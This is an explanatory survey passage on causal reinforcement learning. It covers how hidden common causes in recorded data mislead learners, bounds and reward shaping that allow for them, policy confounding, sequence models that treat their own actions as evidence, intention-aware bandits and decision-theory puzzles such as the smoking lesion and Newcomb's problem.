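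To get tighter bounds, Sharma and colleagues assume that whoever produced the records always chose the best action given everything they could see, and that the learner is given limits on how much better that action was than the alternatives. They can then bound even actions that nobody took. Manski and Nagin tried much the same assumption as the first on the Utah judges, and it is just as open to doubt for physicians. Sharma and colleagues tested their algorithm on ratings of 17 films, with users' occupations visible and their age and gender hidden, and on simulated data, where its advantage grew with the number of actions. *Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) also studies agents that act with only part of the relevant information.

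### Planning for the worst environment

In most reinforcement learning problems, each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, x) for taking action x in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by a factor γ. If the records come from a demonstrator who saw more than the learner, the estimates of both terms may be wrong.

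Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual estimate with a lower bound:

Q(s, x) = P(x|s) × [recorded reward + γ × value of the recorded next state] + P(not x|s) × [a + γ × value of the worst next state]

Here P(x|s) is how often the demonstrator took action x in state s, and a is the lowest possible reward. The learner uses the average of what followed when the demonstrator took the action, and assumes the worst possible outcome for all other occasions. With a single decision and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula reduces to P(X=x, Y=1), the lower bound from the vitamin example.

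A pessimistic planner chooses the action with the highest lower bound. This guarantees a minimum reward, but the action may not be the best one. In the clinic, the lower bound on the cure rate is 20% for treatment 1 and zero for treatment 0, so the planner would choose treatment 1, although treatment 0 would cure twice as many patients. The planner tends to favour whatever the demonstrator did often. The worst-case assumptions also accumulate over time. If the demonstrator takes the action under evaluation half the time at each of ten steps, the recorded path has a weight of about one in a thousand in the bound.

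The deep Q-network in the paper learns these values from screen images. Each recorded step updates the estimates for all actions, using the usual target for the action the demonstrator took and the worst-case target for the rest. Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not the demonstrator. In Pong, they hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the records than they were.

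The three baselines were an ordinary deep Q-network trained on the demonstrator's games, a version with memory, and one that learned from its own play on the masked screen. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, they averaged 0.10, 0.09 and 0.13, and the new method averaged 1.04. In Pong, the new method won by the maximum 21 points, while all three baselines lost by more than 20. It beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, but scored only 131 points in Breakout, compared with the demonstrator's 219.

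These differences are large, but the baselines trained for only one million steps, and Li and colleagues report that the network learning from its own play usually starts to improve after about three million. None of the three baselines is pessimistic about actions missing from the records, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of allowing for hidden causes from the benefit of general caution. The hidden parts of the screen may also have mattered unusually little. Li and colleagues note that a Pong player can win by watching only the ball and its own paddle.

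### Upper bounds as a guide to exploration

A lower bound suits an agent that can learn only from recorded data, but an upper bound is more useful to one that can still experiment, because it can try whatever looks promising and correct its estimate afterwards. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this idea to reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning. Each state gets a number φ, its potential, and the agent receives φ(next state) − φ(current state) on top of its ordinary reward. These additions cancel over an episode, apart from the starting state's potential, so they leave the best policy unchanged. A poor choice of φ can still slow learning a great deal.

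The ideal potential is the highest total reward obtainable from a state. The paper uses an upper bound on it, which assumes the highest possible reward and the best next state instead of the worst. In one example, a robot has to cross a hallway without being able to sense which step size will keep it balanced. The true values are 5.0 for an unstable position and 5.5 for a stable one. Standard estimates from the records of a skilled demonstrator, who could sense the right step, give 10 for both. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's records give −23 for the unstable position and −42 for the stable one, which would penalise the robot for regaining its balance. Bounds computed from both sets of records together are 9.0 and 9.5. These are much too high, but their difference of 0.5 happens to be correct, and shaping depends only on differences. Upper bounds are not guaranteed to have the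 correct differences in other cases.

The experiments use small grid worlds with wind that the demonstrators can feel and the learner can't. One demonstrator takes a short route past lava but moves only when the air is still, so the records make the route look safe. Learners whose potentials came from standard estimates kept being blown into the lava and learned slowly, while those whose potentials came from the causal bounds soon found a safe route. In an open grid without lava, all the shaped learners did about equally well. The learner without shaping did badly, but Li and colleagues had expected this because its settings did not suit the rewards in these worlds.

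Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the method to simulated robots whose movements vary continuously. Any exact movement then has probability zero, so P(x|s) no longer works as a weight. They use a probability density instead, and look for the best nearby state rather than the best of all states. The theorem does not cover these approximations, so the learned potential may no longer be an upper bound.

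Each of the 18 test environments removed one or more sensor readings from the learner's input. The new method averaged 1.29 relative to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with the same readings missing. Two kinds of shaping that ignore hidden causes averaged 0.85 and 0.96. The new method helped most with a one-legged hopping robot that could not sense the angle of its thigh, where the score rose from 1,450 to 2,762. When the robot lost all four readings of its position, shaping made no difference.

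A recurrent version of soft actor-critic, which has a memory of earlier observations, had a higher average of 1.93 without using the records. Its median was 0.89, against 1.09 for causal shaping, because it did very well in a few environments and poorly in many others. With a running robot that could not sense its forward speed, it scored 7,939, against 1,103 for causal shaping. Presumably a network with memory can infer much of the missing speed from successive readings of the other sensors, so the variable is no longer hidden from it.

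## Does an agent that chooses its own actions escape the problem?

Without further assumptions, somebody else's records give only bounds on an effect. Most reinforcement learning agents do not depend on such records because they choose their own actions, and setting an action separates a direct effect from a hidden common cause. This is the main objection to the claim that rewards alone cannot be used to distinguish the two, and it is correct for an agent that picks its actions at random. For other agents, whether the objection holds depends on what influences their choices and how much of that they record.

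### Random actions

The chance of the outcome Y among episodes with action x is an average over the values c of the hidden cause:

P(Y|X = x) = Σ P(Y|x, c) P(c|x)

If someone sets X to x, the average becomes

P(Y|do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y|x, c) P(c)

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two formulas for average reward that differ only in how they weight each value of C. The first weights it by how common it is among episodes with action x, P(c|x), and the second by how common it is overall, P(c). If the agent picks X by a random draw independent of C, then C has the same distribution after every action, so P(c|x) equals P(c) and the two averages are the same.

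The draw need not give every action the same probability. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2021) treats a policy that ignores the hidden cause as a "stochastic intervention", which sets the action's distribution instead of a single value.

Suppose a coin toss decides who takes vitamins. In model B, half of each group has a comfortable income, so 50% of each group stay well. In model A, the rates are still 80% with vitamins and 20% without. The reward formula is the same as before, but the average rewards now differ between the models because the coin toss determines the actions.

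It does not take many episodes to see the difference. If the agent tries each action 25 times, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates p₁ and p₀ (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/25 + p₀(1 − p₀)/25)

In model A, the true difference is 0.6 and the standard error of the observed difference is √(0.0064 + 0.0064), or 0.11. In model B, the true difference is zero and the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. An agent that chooses model A when the observed difference exceeds 0.3, and model B otherwise, will be wrong about 2% of the time if B is true and less than 1% of the time if A is true.

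The likelihood ratio stayed at 1 for passive records of any length, but it now changes with every episode. Each episode in which X and Y agree multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each episode in which they differ multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Model A typically produces about 40 agreements in 50 episodes, and that result multiplies the odds in its favour by about 15,000.

Random trials reveal the effect of X, but they alone can't show whether a hidden common cause influenced other people's choices. Detecting that requires both the trials and the records of those choices. If X and Y are strongly associated in the records but unrelated in the trials, something must have influenced both in the records.

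### Knowing the causes of one's own actions

Few agents always choose at random, since they are supposed to favour actions that work. Schulte and Poupart argue that ordinary reward averages are still causal for an agent that learns online. They start from the lemma that if we condition on every direct cause of an action, the conditional probabilities of all other variables are the same whether the action occurred naturally or someone set it.

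The proof uses the fact that the joint probability of all the variables in a causal graph is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Intervening on the action removes the action's factor from that product. But once we hold the action's causes fixed, that factor is the same in every term, so it cancels when we calculate a conditional probability. Random choice is the special case in which the action has no causes to hold fixed.

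Schulte and Poupart argue that an online agent has access to all the causes of its actions, and so can condition on them, because "an agent is transparent to itself". They call the policy that acts and the policy being trained observation-equivalent if both rely on the same observations. When the policies are observation-equivalent, whatever led the agent to act is also available when it learns, including its beliefs about the parts of the environment it can't see, which it infers from earlier observations and actions.

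A common way to explore is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Both kinds of choice use the same observations, so the argument covers them. It also covers agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of their own earlier experience, even though older versions of the policy produced it. Online learning is not the only setting that qualifies:

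| Setting | Same observations for actor and learner | Conditional and interventional probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Online, learning from the current policy's actions | yes | equal |
| Online, with a replay buffer | yes | equal |
| Offline, with nothing relevant hidden | yes | equal |
| Evaluating the same policy that produced the data | yes | equal |
| Offline, evaluating another policy, with part of the environment hidden | not necessarily | may differ |

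Schulte and Poupart's example of offline learning with nothing hidden is the Go program AlphaGo, which began by training on records of masters' games. A Go player may have private reasons for a move, but the position on the board determines what the move can achieve. They conclude that the two kinds of probability differ when learning is offline and off-policy and the learner sees only part of the environment.

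They illustrate the difference with a hockey player and a coach. Three conditions each hold with probability 1/2: the player is healthy, she is close to the goal, and the goalkeeper is healthy. The player shoots exactly when she is healthy and close. A shot scores if she is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy.

The coach's records include the player's position but not her health. Everyone who shot from close to the goal was healthy, and half of those shots went in. But if the coach orders a player who is close to the goal to shoot, she is healthy only half the time, and her chance of scoring falls to 1/4. The player knows her own health, and when she is healthy and close, her chance is 1/2 whether she decides to shoot or someone tells her to.

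The coach's mistake carries over to plans with several steps. Suppose the coach tells players who are close to shoot half the time and pass otherwise, and a pass keeps the attack going with probability 1/2. If V is the expected number of goals from such an attack, the records suggest

V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V

which gives V = 1/3. Replacing the chance of scoring with the correct 1/4 changes the first term to 1/2 × 1/4, and V is only 1/6.

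### The cost of relying on someone else's records

A learner that relies on the records from model B expects a success rate of 0.8 from always choosing X = 1 but gets 0.5. This error reduces its reward only if X = 1 carries a penalty or a better action exists. Because X = 1 appears in the records to raise the success rate by 0.6, the learner would accept a penalty of up to 0.6 per episode for choosing it, even though it has no effect. The learner would also reject a third action with a known success rate of 0.7, lowering its expected reward by 0.2 per episode.

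Later experience does not always correct the error. Suppose an agent starts with 500 records of each action from model B, and taking X = 1 reduces the reward by 0.1. The average rewards in these records are 0.7 for X = 1 and 0.2 for X = 0. If the agent always takes the action with the higher average, it chooses X = 1, and that average gradually falls towards its true value of 0.4. Because 0.4 is more than 0.2, the agent never tries X = 0, whose true average reward is 0.5.

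Random exploration solves this eventually. If the agent chooses at random in one episode out of ten, it tries X = 0 in one out of twenty, and the old records keep that action's average too low for over 20,000 episodes. An agent that discarded the records would find a difference of two standard errors after trying each action 200 times. Methods that combine records with experiments therefore either use the records only to set bounds or correct them first. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues (2024) warn in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* that a learner who takes such records at face value can do arbitrarily worse than the people who produced them.

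Medical records can mislead in the same way. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared treatments for kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture, succeeded in 83%. Statistics textbooks often use this study as an example, with the patients divided by the size of their stones. Their counts add up to the published totals:

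| | Open surgery | Percutaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than percutaneous treatment for both small and large stones. It did worse overall because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of the percutaneous patients. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result, so it is a hidden common cause for anyone who sees only those two.

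To estimate each treatment's success rate if all 700 patients had received it, we can weight its rates for small and large stones by the share of patients with each size, 51% small and 49% large. This gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the percutaneous method, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures. The calculation assumes that stone size is the only common cause, and this kind of adjustment requires a record of the right variables. An agent that earned a point per success and saw only treatments and results would choose the percutaneous method and lose about five successes per hundred patients.

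A hospital that assigned treatments by coin toss could compare them without knowing stone size. But because the success rates are so close, it would need about 430 patients per treatment before the difference was twice its standard error.

### Online learners with incomplete records

The argument for online learning requires that the agent's data include everything that influenced its actions. An agent can learn from its own experience and still fail to meet this requirement. (Its inclinations may also depend on a hidden cause without its knowing, which raises separate questions.)

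The problem can remain if someone else can override the agent's choice. Wang and colleagues mention patients who do not follow their prescriptions, and a person supervising a machine may also override it. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend vitamins, but half the people ignore it and take vitamins only if they have a comfortable income. In model B, 75% of the people who take vitamins then have a comfortable income, compared with 25% of those who don't. The two groups' chances of staying well are 0.65 and 0.35, although vitamins do nothing.

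The agent can avoid this error by comparing people according to what it recommended rather than what they did. It chose each recommendation by coin flip, so in model B both groups stay well half the time. In model A, with income now irrelevant to health, the rates are 0.65 and 0.35. This difference is only half the true effect, because half the people ignored the advice, but it still shows that vitamins work. The agent must therefore record its recommendation separately from the action taken, because a log of actions alone would show a difference in both models.

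An agent can also mistake a common cause for an effect of its actions if it doesn't record what it based them on. Suppose vitamins have no effect, and half of people have a comfortable income, which gives them a 0.8 chance of staying well in each of two months, compared with 0.2 for everyone else. The agent gives vitamins in the second month to those who stayed well in the first. Of these people, 80% have a comfortable income, so their chance of staying well again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For the others it is 0.32. If the agent stores only the second month's actions and outcomes, vitamins will appear to have a large benefit, even though nobody else interfered and the agent never observed anyone's income.

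Under the lemma, the agent must compare people who had the same first-month outcome, because that outcome caused the action. But everyone who stayed well in the first month received vitamins and nobody else did, so the agent cannot make this comparison. If it had chosen at random in one case out of ten, it would have found that people who were well in the first month had a 0.68 chance of staying well with or without vitamins. Even then, an agent with no memory of the first month would find a 0.66 chance of being well with vitamins and 0.34 without.

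The hockey player has the same difficulty. She never shoots when she is unwell, so she cannot learn from experience what would happen if she did. The lemma applies only to actions that sometimes occur under the circumstances in question. The assumption-free bounds don't help either. For rewards between 0 and 1, their width is 1 minus the action's frequency, so they exclude no possible value if the action is never taken.

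By the same formula, the interval for an action that someone always takes has width zero. A hidden cause cannot influence a choice that never changes, so always taking the action is equivalent to intervening on it. Data from two policies that rarely vary can therefore be more informative than data from one that varies often. Suppose 95% of people take vitamins in one town and 5% in another, and the towns are otherwise alike. In both towns, the success rate is 0.8 among people who take vitamins and 0.2 among those who don't. The first town's records imply that the success rate would be between 0.76 and 0.81 if everyone took vitamins, and the second town's imply that it would be between 0.19 and 0.24 if no one did. The effect must then be between 0.52 and 0.62, whereas the bounds from a single table always include zero.

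Azizi and colleagues used this idea in three small simulated tasks. Agents that started with causal bounds from one record lost less reward than agents without any, and a second record from a different policy improved the results considerably. The calculation fails if the two records come from different environments, for example if the town with more vitamins is also richer.

### Habits that make a location predict reward

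An agent may have all its past observations and still learn to ignore some that matter. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a form of this problem called policy confounding. The agent's own policy creates an association between some feature of its situation and the reward, and the association disappears if the agent reaches the same situation another way.

In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It earns 1 point for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for every step. The agent sees the signal only at the start, so at first it has to remember the colour to choose the right goal. Once it has settled on one route for green and a separate route for purple, its location is enough to determine which goal is correct, and its neural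 network can ignore the remembered signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then tested them with a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Both routes had been available in the original maze, so the test involved no unfamiliar places.

Under the learned policy, arriving at the green goal always earns a point, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The do-operator represents placing the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal. The agent then gains or loses a point depending on what the signal was. The signal is thus a common cause of location and reward, hidden only in the sense that the network has stopped using it. Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that an agent that conditioned on its whole history would still have the correct probabilities. *Breaking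 Habits* (2025) distinguishes this confounding from the kind that arises when an agent imitates someone else, because here the agent itself helps create the misleading association.

How badly this affects an agent depends on how varied its data is. Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms in three small grid worlds. PPO, a policy-gradient method, learns only from actions taken by its current policy. Its score in the altered environments rose and then fell as its policy settled on one route. DQN, a deep Q-network, learns from a replay buffer that mixes data from many earlier policies, and it performed optimally in both the original and the altered environments.

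DQN lost this advantage in the maze when its buffer held 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, since a small buffer soon contains only experiences from the agent's recent behavior. With the small buffer, DQN did well again when it continued to choose actions at random 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the maze.

Random actions did not help enough in another of the grid worlds, where the agent had to collect a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. The agent used its location to tell whether it had the key, so it failed when a test placed it near the door without one. Presumably a few random steps rarely bring an agent to the door without the key, so training still included almost no examples of that situation. Exploration has to break the specific association that misleads the agent, and a fixed rate of random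 actions does not guarantee this.

Suau and colleagues used deliberately simple environments and do not claim to know how common the problem is in realistic ones. They cite earlier experiments in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions to choose what to do next. These cues also work only while the agent keeps to its usual path.

### A model's own actions as evidence

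A learner can draw false conclusions even from data on random choices if it analyses them as though somebody better informed had made the choices. This can happen with sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert's actions and their results can act by drawing its next action from its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

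Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model has no information about the prize's location, so it predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2, and picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records of the expert's choices, the opened box always held the prize, so the model now predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have predicted with certainty that the prize was there. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model's random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

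This error can outweigh contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also consider a bandit with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitates this expert without knowing the best arm, and chooses arm 3. If it treats that choice as if the expert had made it, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other particular arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If arm 3 then fails to pay out, the odds fall by a factor of 3, because a failure is three times as likely on a bad arm. Each time the model chooses an arm and it fails, the odds that this arm is the best therefore double.

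In one of three sample runs, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and earned only 5 rewards, although arm 1 was the best. In another run it settled mostly on a wrong arm, and in the third it found the right one. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's actions as interventions, by leaving out the factor of 6, the model moved towards the best arm in all three runs. Three runs prove little by themselves, but the calculation explains the pattern.

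As Ortega and colleagues note, this problem differs from that of the coach and the clinic. The coach has data in which a hidden cause influenced the actions. The model chose its actions independently of the hidden cause but wrongly calculates as though the hidden cause had influenced them. Standard reinforcement learning avoids this mistake because it does not treat actions as random events to be explained. For example, a bandit algorithm averages the rewards from arm 3 without inferring anything from having chosen arm 3.

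Language models are sequence models, so they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should learn about the user's intentions from the user's words but not from its own. In practice the difference may be small, because the user's words often make the intention clear. It matters more when those words are ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. Training a new model on text that an earlier one produced would reinforce the earlier model's errors in the same way.

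One remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert reveal what he would have done in the same situation. Training then adjusts the model's prediction towards the expert's answer. The model's own action remains in the history, but because the expert did not choose it, the model learns not to draw conclusions from it about the hidden cause. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A fixed set of records contains only what followed the expert's own actions, and Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training from such records. Even a record of every possible sequence would not solve it, because a continuation that begins with the model's action may come from a case in which the hidden cause was different.

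## What if the agent's own inclination reveals the hidden cause?

A sequence model goes wrong when it treats its own random choice as evidence about a hidden cause. Some agents, by contrast, have inclinations that do depend on the hidden cause, and they lose that information if they choose at random instead. Random choice still gives the correct average effect of each action, but the action with the best average may be wrong for the case at hand.

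### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is drunk. A gambler picks M1 if he is drunk and the lights are blinking, or if neither is the case, and otherwise he picks M2. He doesn't know that these two things influence him, but the casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that adjust the odds:

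| | Gambler's inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time, which averages 15% both overall and on each machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers and assign them to machines at random. These players win (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time on M1, and they also win 30% on M2, so the casino passes the inspection.

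A gambler who always went against his inclination would win 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time in the four rows, or 45% on average. Even someone who could see both the lights and the gambler's condition couldn't do better, because the machine the gambler isn't inclined to play is the better one in every row.

A standard bandit algorithm cannot find this strategy. It keeps one average per machine, and since its choices are independent of drink and lights, both averages approach 30%. Playing more rounds won't separate them. In the gamblers' own records, both averages are 15%, so the choice of machine appears not to matter in either source. But the gap between 15% and 30% reveals a hidden common cause.

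The result also holds without an exact tie. In a second casino from the same paper, gamblers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but gamblers assigned a machine at random win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. M1 therefore looks better in the records, even though M2 wins more often in the experiment. The best strategy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

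### Comparing actions for each intention

Let Y_x be the outcome that would follow if the agent took action x, and let x′ be the action it intends to take. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action with the highest E[Y|do(x)], an average over everyone. The regret decision criterion of Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl instead picks the action x with the highest

E[Y_x | X = x′]

which is the average outcome of x on the occasions when the agent intends x′. For a gambler who intends to play M1, this is 0.15 for M1 and 0.45 for M2, so he should switch.

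This question is on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, because it asks how people who would choose M1 would do on M2. Records of players' own choices show win rates only for the machine each player would choose. With two actions, we can calculate the other win rates by combining those records with a random trial. Half the players sent to M2 would have chosen it anyway and win 15% of the time, so the other half must win 45% of the time to bring the average to 30%. With three actions, the players who would have chosen something else fall into two groups, and one average can't determine both of their win rates.

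The agent can also measure the quantity directly. It stops just before acting, records its intended action, and then picks an action at random, so the rounds with the same intention form a small randomised trial. It keeps a separate average reward for each pair of intention and action, and once these averages are accurate, it takes the best action for each intention. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their book that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best policy that ignores intentions, since the agent can always disregard what it recorded. The two policies do equally well if no hidden common cause links the intended action to the outcome.

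An agent's inclination can also be a good guide. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) describes a model in which the action, left alone, always differs from a hidden coin toss, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Leaving the action alone earns 1 every time, while fixing it at either value earns 0.5 on average. A learner that considers only the two fixed actions never discovers that not interfering is better.

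Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the criterion with Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that draws a plausible success rate for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Regret over 1,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, was as follows:

| | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| With the intention recorded | 11.03 | 13.39 |
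| With the intention and gamblers' records | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure follows from the payout table, since a win rate of 30% instead of 45% means 0.15 fewer wins per round. Most of the improvement comes from recording the intention. The third version also uses the ordinary gamblers' win rates as its starting estimates for following an inclination, and it favours whichever machine looks better early on. The experiment doesn't separate the benefits of these two changes.

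The second version is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns the best action for each value of an observed variable. Here, that variable is the agent's intention. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that not every variable is a suitable context, and they add in their later book that an intention normally disappears once something else sets the action. That affects how to get the data, but once an agent has stored its intention, the calculation is the same as for any other context.

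The simulated inclinations also follow the casino's rule perfectly. If they departed from it at random one time in ten, gamblers who went against their inclination would win 42% of the time, still well above 30%. If the inclinations departed from it half the time, they would be useless.

### When an artificial agent has an intention

An ordinary bandit algorithm has no intention in the relevant sense. Its next choice depends on earlier rewards and random numbers, and neither is related to whether the lights are blinking now, so recording the choice before acting on it would only divide the rounds into groups that don't differ. In the simulations, the inclination belonged to a gambler, and the algorithm in effect advised him.

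An intention helps only if the process that proposes the action uses information missing from the learner's data, and the learner can see the proposal and overrule it. The clearest case is a person working with a machine. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a store manager who proposes whether to restock, and software that sees the stock level and his proposal. In their deliberately artificial example, the expected reward per decision is 0.1 for following the manager and 0.9 for doing the opposite. They describe a trade-off between a system's autonomy and its performance, because software that replaced the manager entirely would lose the information in his proposals.

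Both roles could also exist inside one machine. Suppose a neural network in a self-driving car turns camera images into a proposed manoeuvre, and a separate module learns from proposals, manoeuvres and rewards without access to the images. A proposal to brake may then indicate that the car in front has its tail light on. If the module also stored the images, it would meet Schulte and Poupart's condition for online learning, and the proposal would add no information.

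The process that generates the proposals must also stay the same. If a gambler learns of the 45% figure and starts to feel drawn to the other machine, going against this new inclination takes him back to 15%. Agents may change their minds several times before they act, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the last choice as the intention. Similarly, if a network's proposals change during training, averages from its earlier proposals may no longer apply.

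Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) point out in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary experiment may not be available in medicine. They instead use a weaker clue, whether the patient followed the algorithm's recommendation. Their hierarchical algorithm runs three learners and learns which to rely on. One credits the reward to the recommended treatment, one credits it to the treatment taken, and one uses only cases where the two agree. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the best version saved 9.2 more patients than random treatment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance.

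### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists have long argued about a similar problem. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one takes them, which corresponds to P(Y|X). Causal decision theory ranks them by their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of outcomes on options in this theory as causal rather than merely evidential. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula

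U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

where A is an act and each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does. The weights P(K) do not depend on the act. If K is the value of the hidden cause, they are the same weights as in the formula for P(Y|do(X)). An evidential theorist would use P(K|A), as one does when reading averages from a record.

Causal and evidential decision theory seem to disagree about the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss alongside Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The example assumes that Fisher's genotype hypothesis is true. A lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under causal decision theory, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. Under evidential decision theory, it appears she should abstain because smokers get cancer more often, even though abstaining would not protect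 her.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and that 20% of carriers get cancer while nobody else does. The lesion influences smoking through a craving, which 90% of carriers and 10% of other people feel. Of those with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Then 74% of smokers carry the lesion but only 26% of non-smokers do, so their cancer rates are 14.8% and 5.2%.

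The "tickle" reply is that a person deciding whether to smoke already knows whether she has the craving. If she has it, her risk of cancer is 18% whether she smokes or not, and if she doesn't, it is 2% either way. Because the craving screens off smoking from cancer, smoking gives her no further evidence about her risk, and under both theories she should smoke if she enjoys it. A comment in the online discussion *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* adds that the motive for giving up smoking matters, since giving it up because you can't stand tobacco is evidence of better health, but giving it up to avoid cancer is not evidence either way.

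People cannot feel every influence on their decisions, so the philosopher Ellery Eells applied the reply to deliberation itself. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), he argued that a fully rational agent works out how desirable each option is, leans towards one, and then recalculates with that leaning taken into account. Eells concluded that evidential decision theory gives correct advice to agents who monitor their own beliefs and desires in this way.

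The reply works only if the lesion affects the choice solely through what the agent knows about herself. Suppose the lesion also weakens her resolve, so that among people who feel the craving, 90% of carriers smoke but only 50% of non-carriers do. In this group, the cancer rates are 18.8% for smokers and 12.9% for non-smokers. Smoking is again evidence of the lesion, and the two theories disagree.

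The regret decision criterion also takes the agent's inclination as known, but it then compares the effects of actions, so the inclination doesn't have to capture everything about the hidden cause. The inclination changes only the agent's estimate of her risk in the smoking case, but in the casino it also changes which action is best.

A reward can reflect one side of this dispute. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score which an overseer assigns by calculating the expected value of each action. An overseer who reasoned evidentially would give smoking a low score because smokers tend to get cancer, while one who reasoned causally would not. An agent that learned from these scores might therefore follow the overseer's decision theory rather than its own, and Oesterheld works out when each theory determines the agent's behaviour.

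### When the reward depends on the policy

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, but agents who take one box usually leave richer.

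Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a version in which the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the random draw that selects its action. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. With smaller prizes, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5. The expected rewards are then:

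| Policy | Taking one box | Taking both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box (p = 1) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Either, equally often (p = 0.5) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always both boxes (p = 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under every policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, but the best policy is to always take one. Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which choose actions by their estimated rewards, as Q-learning does. If such a learner settled on one box but still occasionally tried both, those trials would earn 15 instead of 10, so it would begin to take both more often. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty more often, and the learner would end up earning 5.

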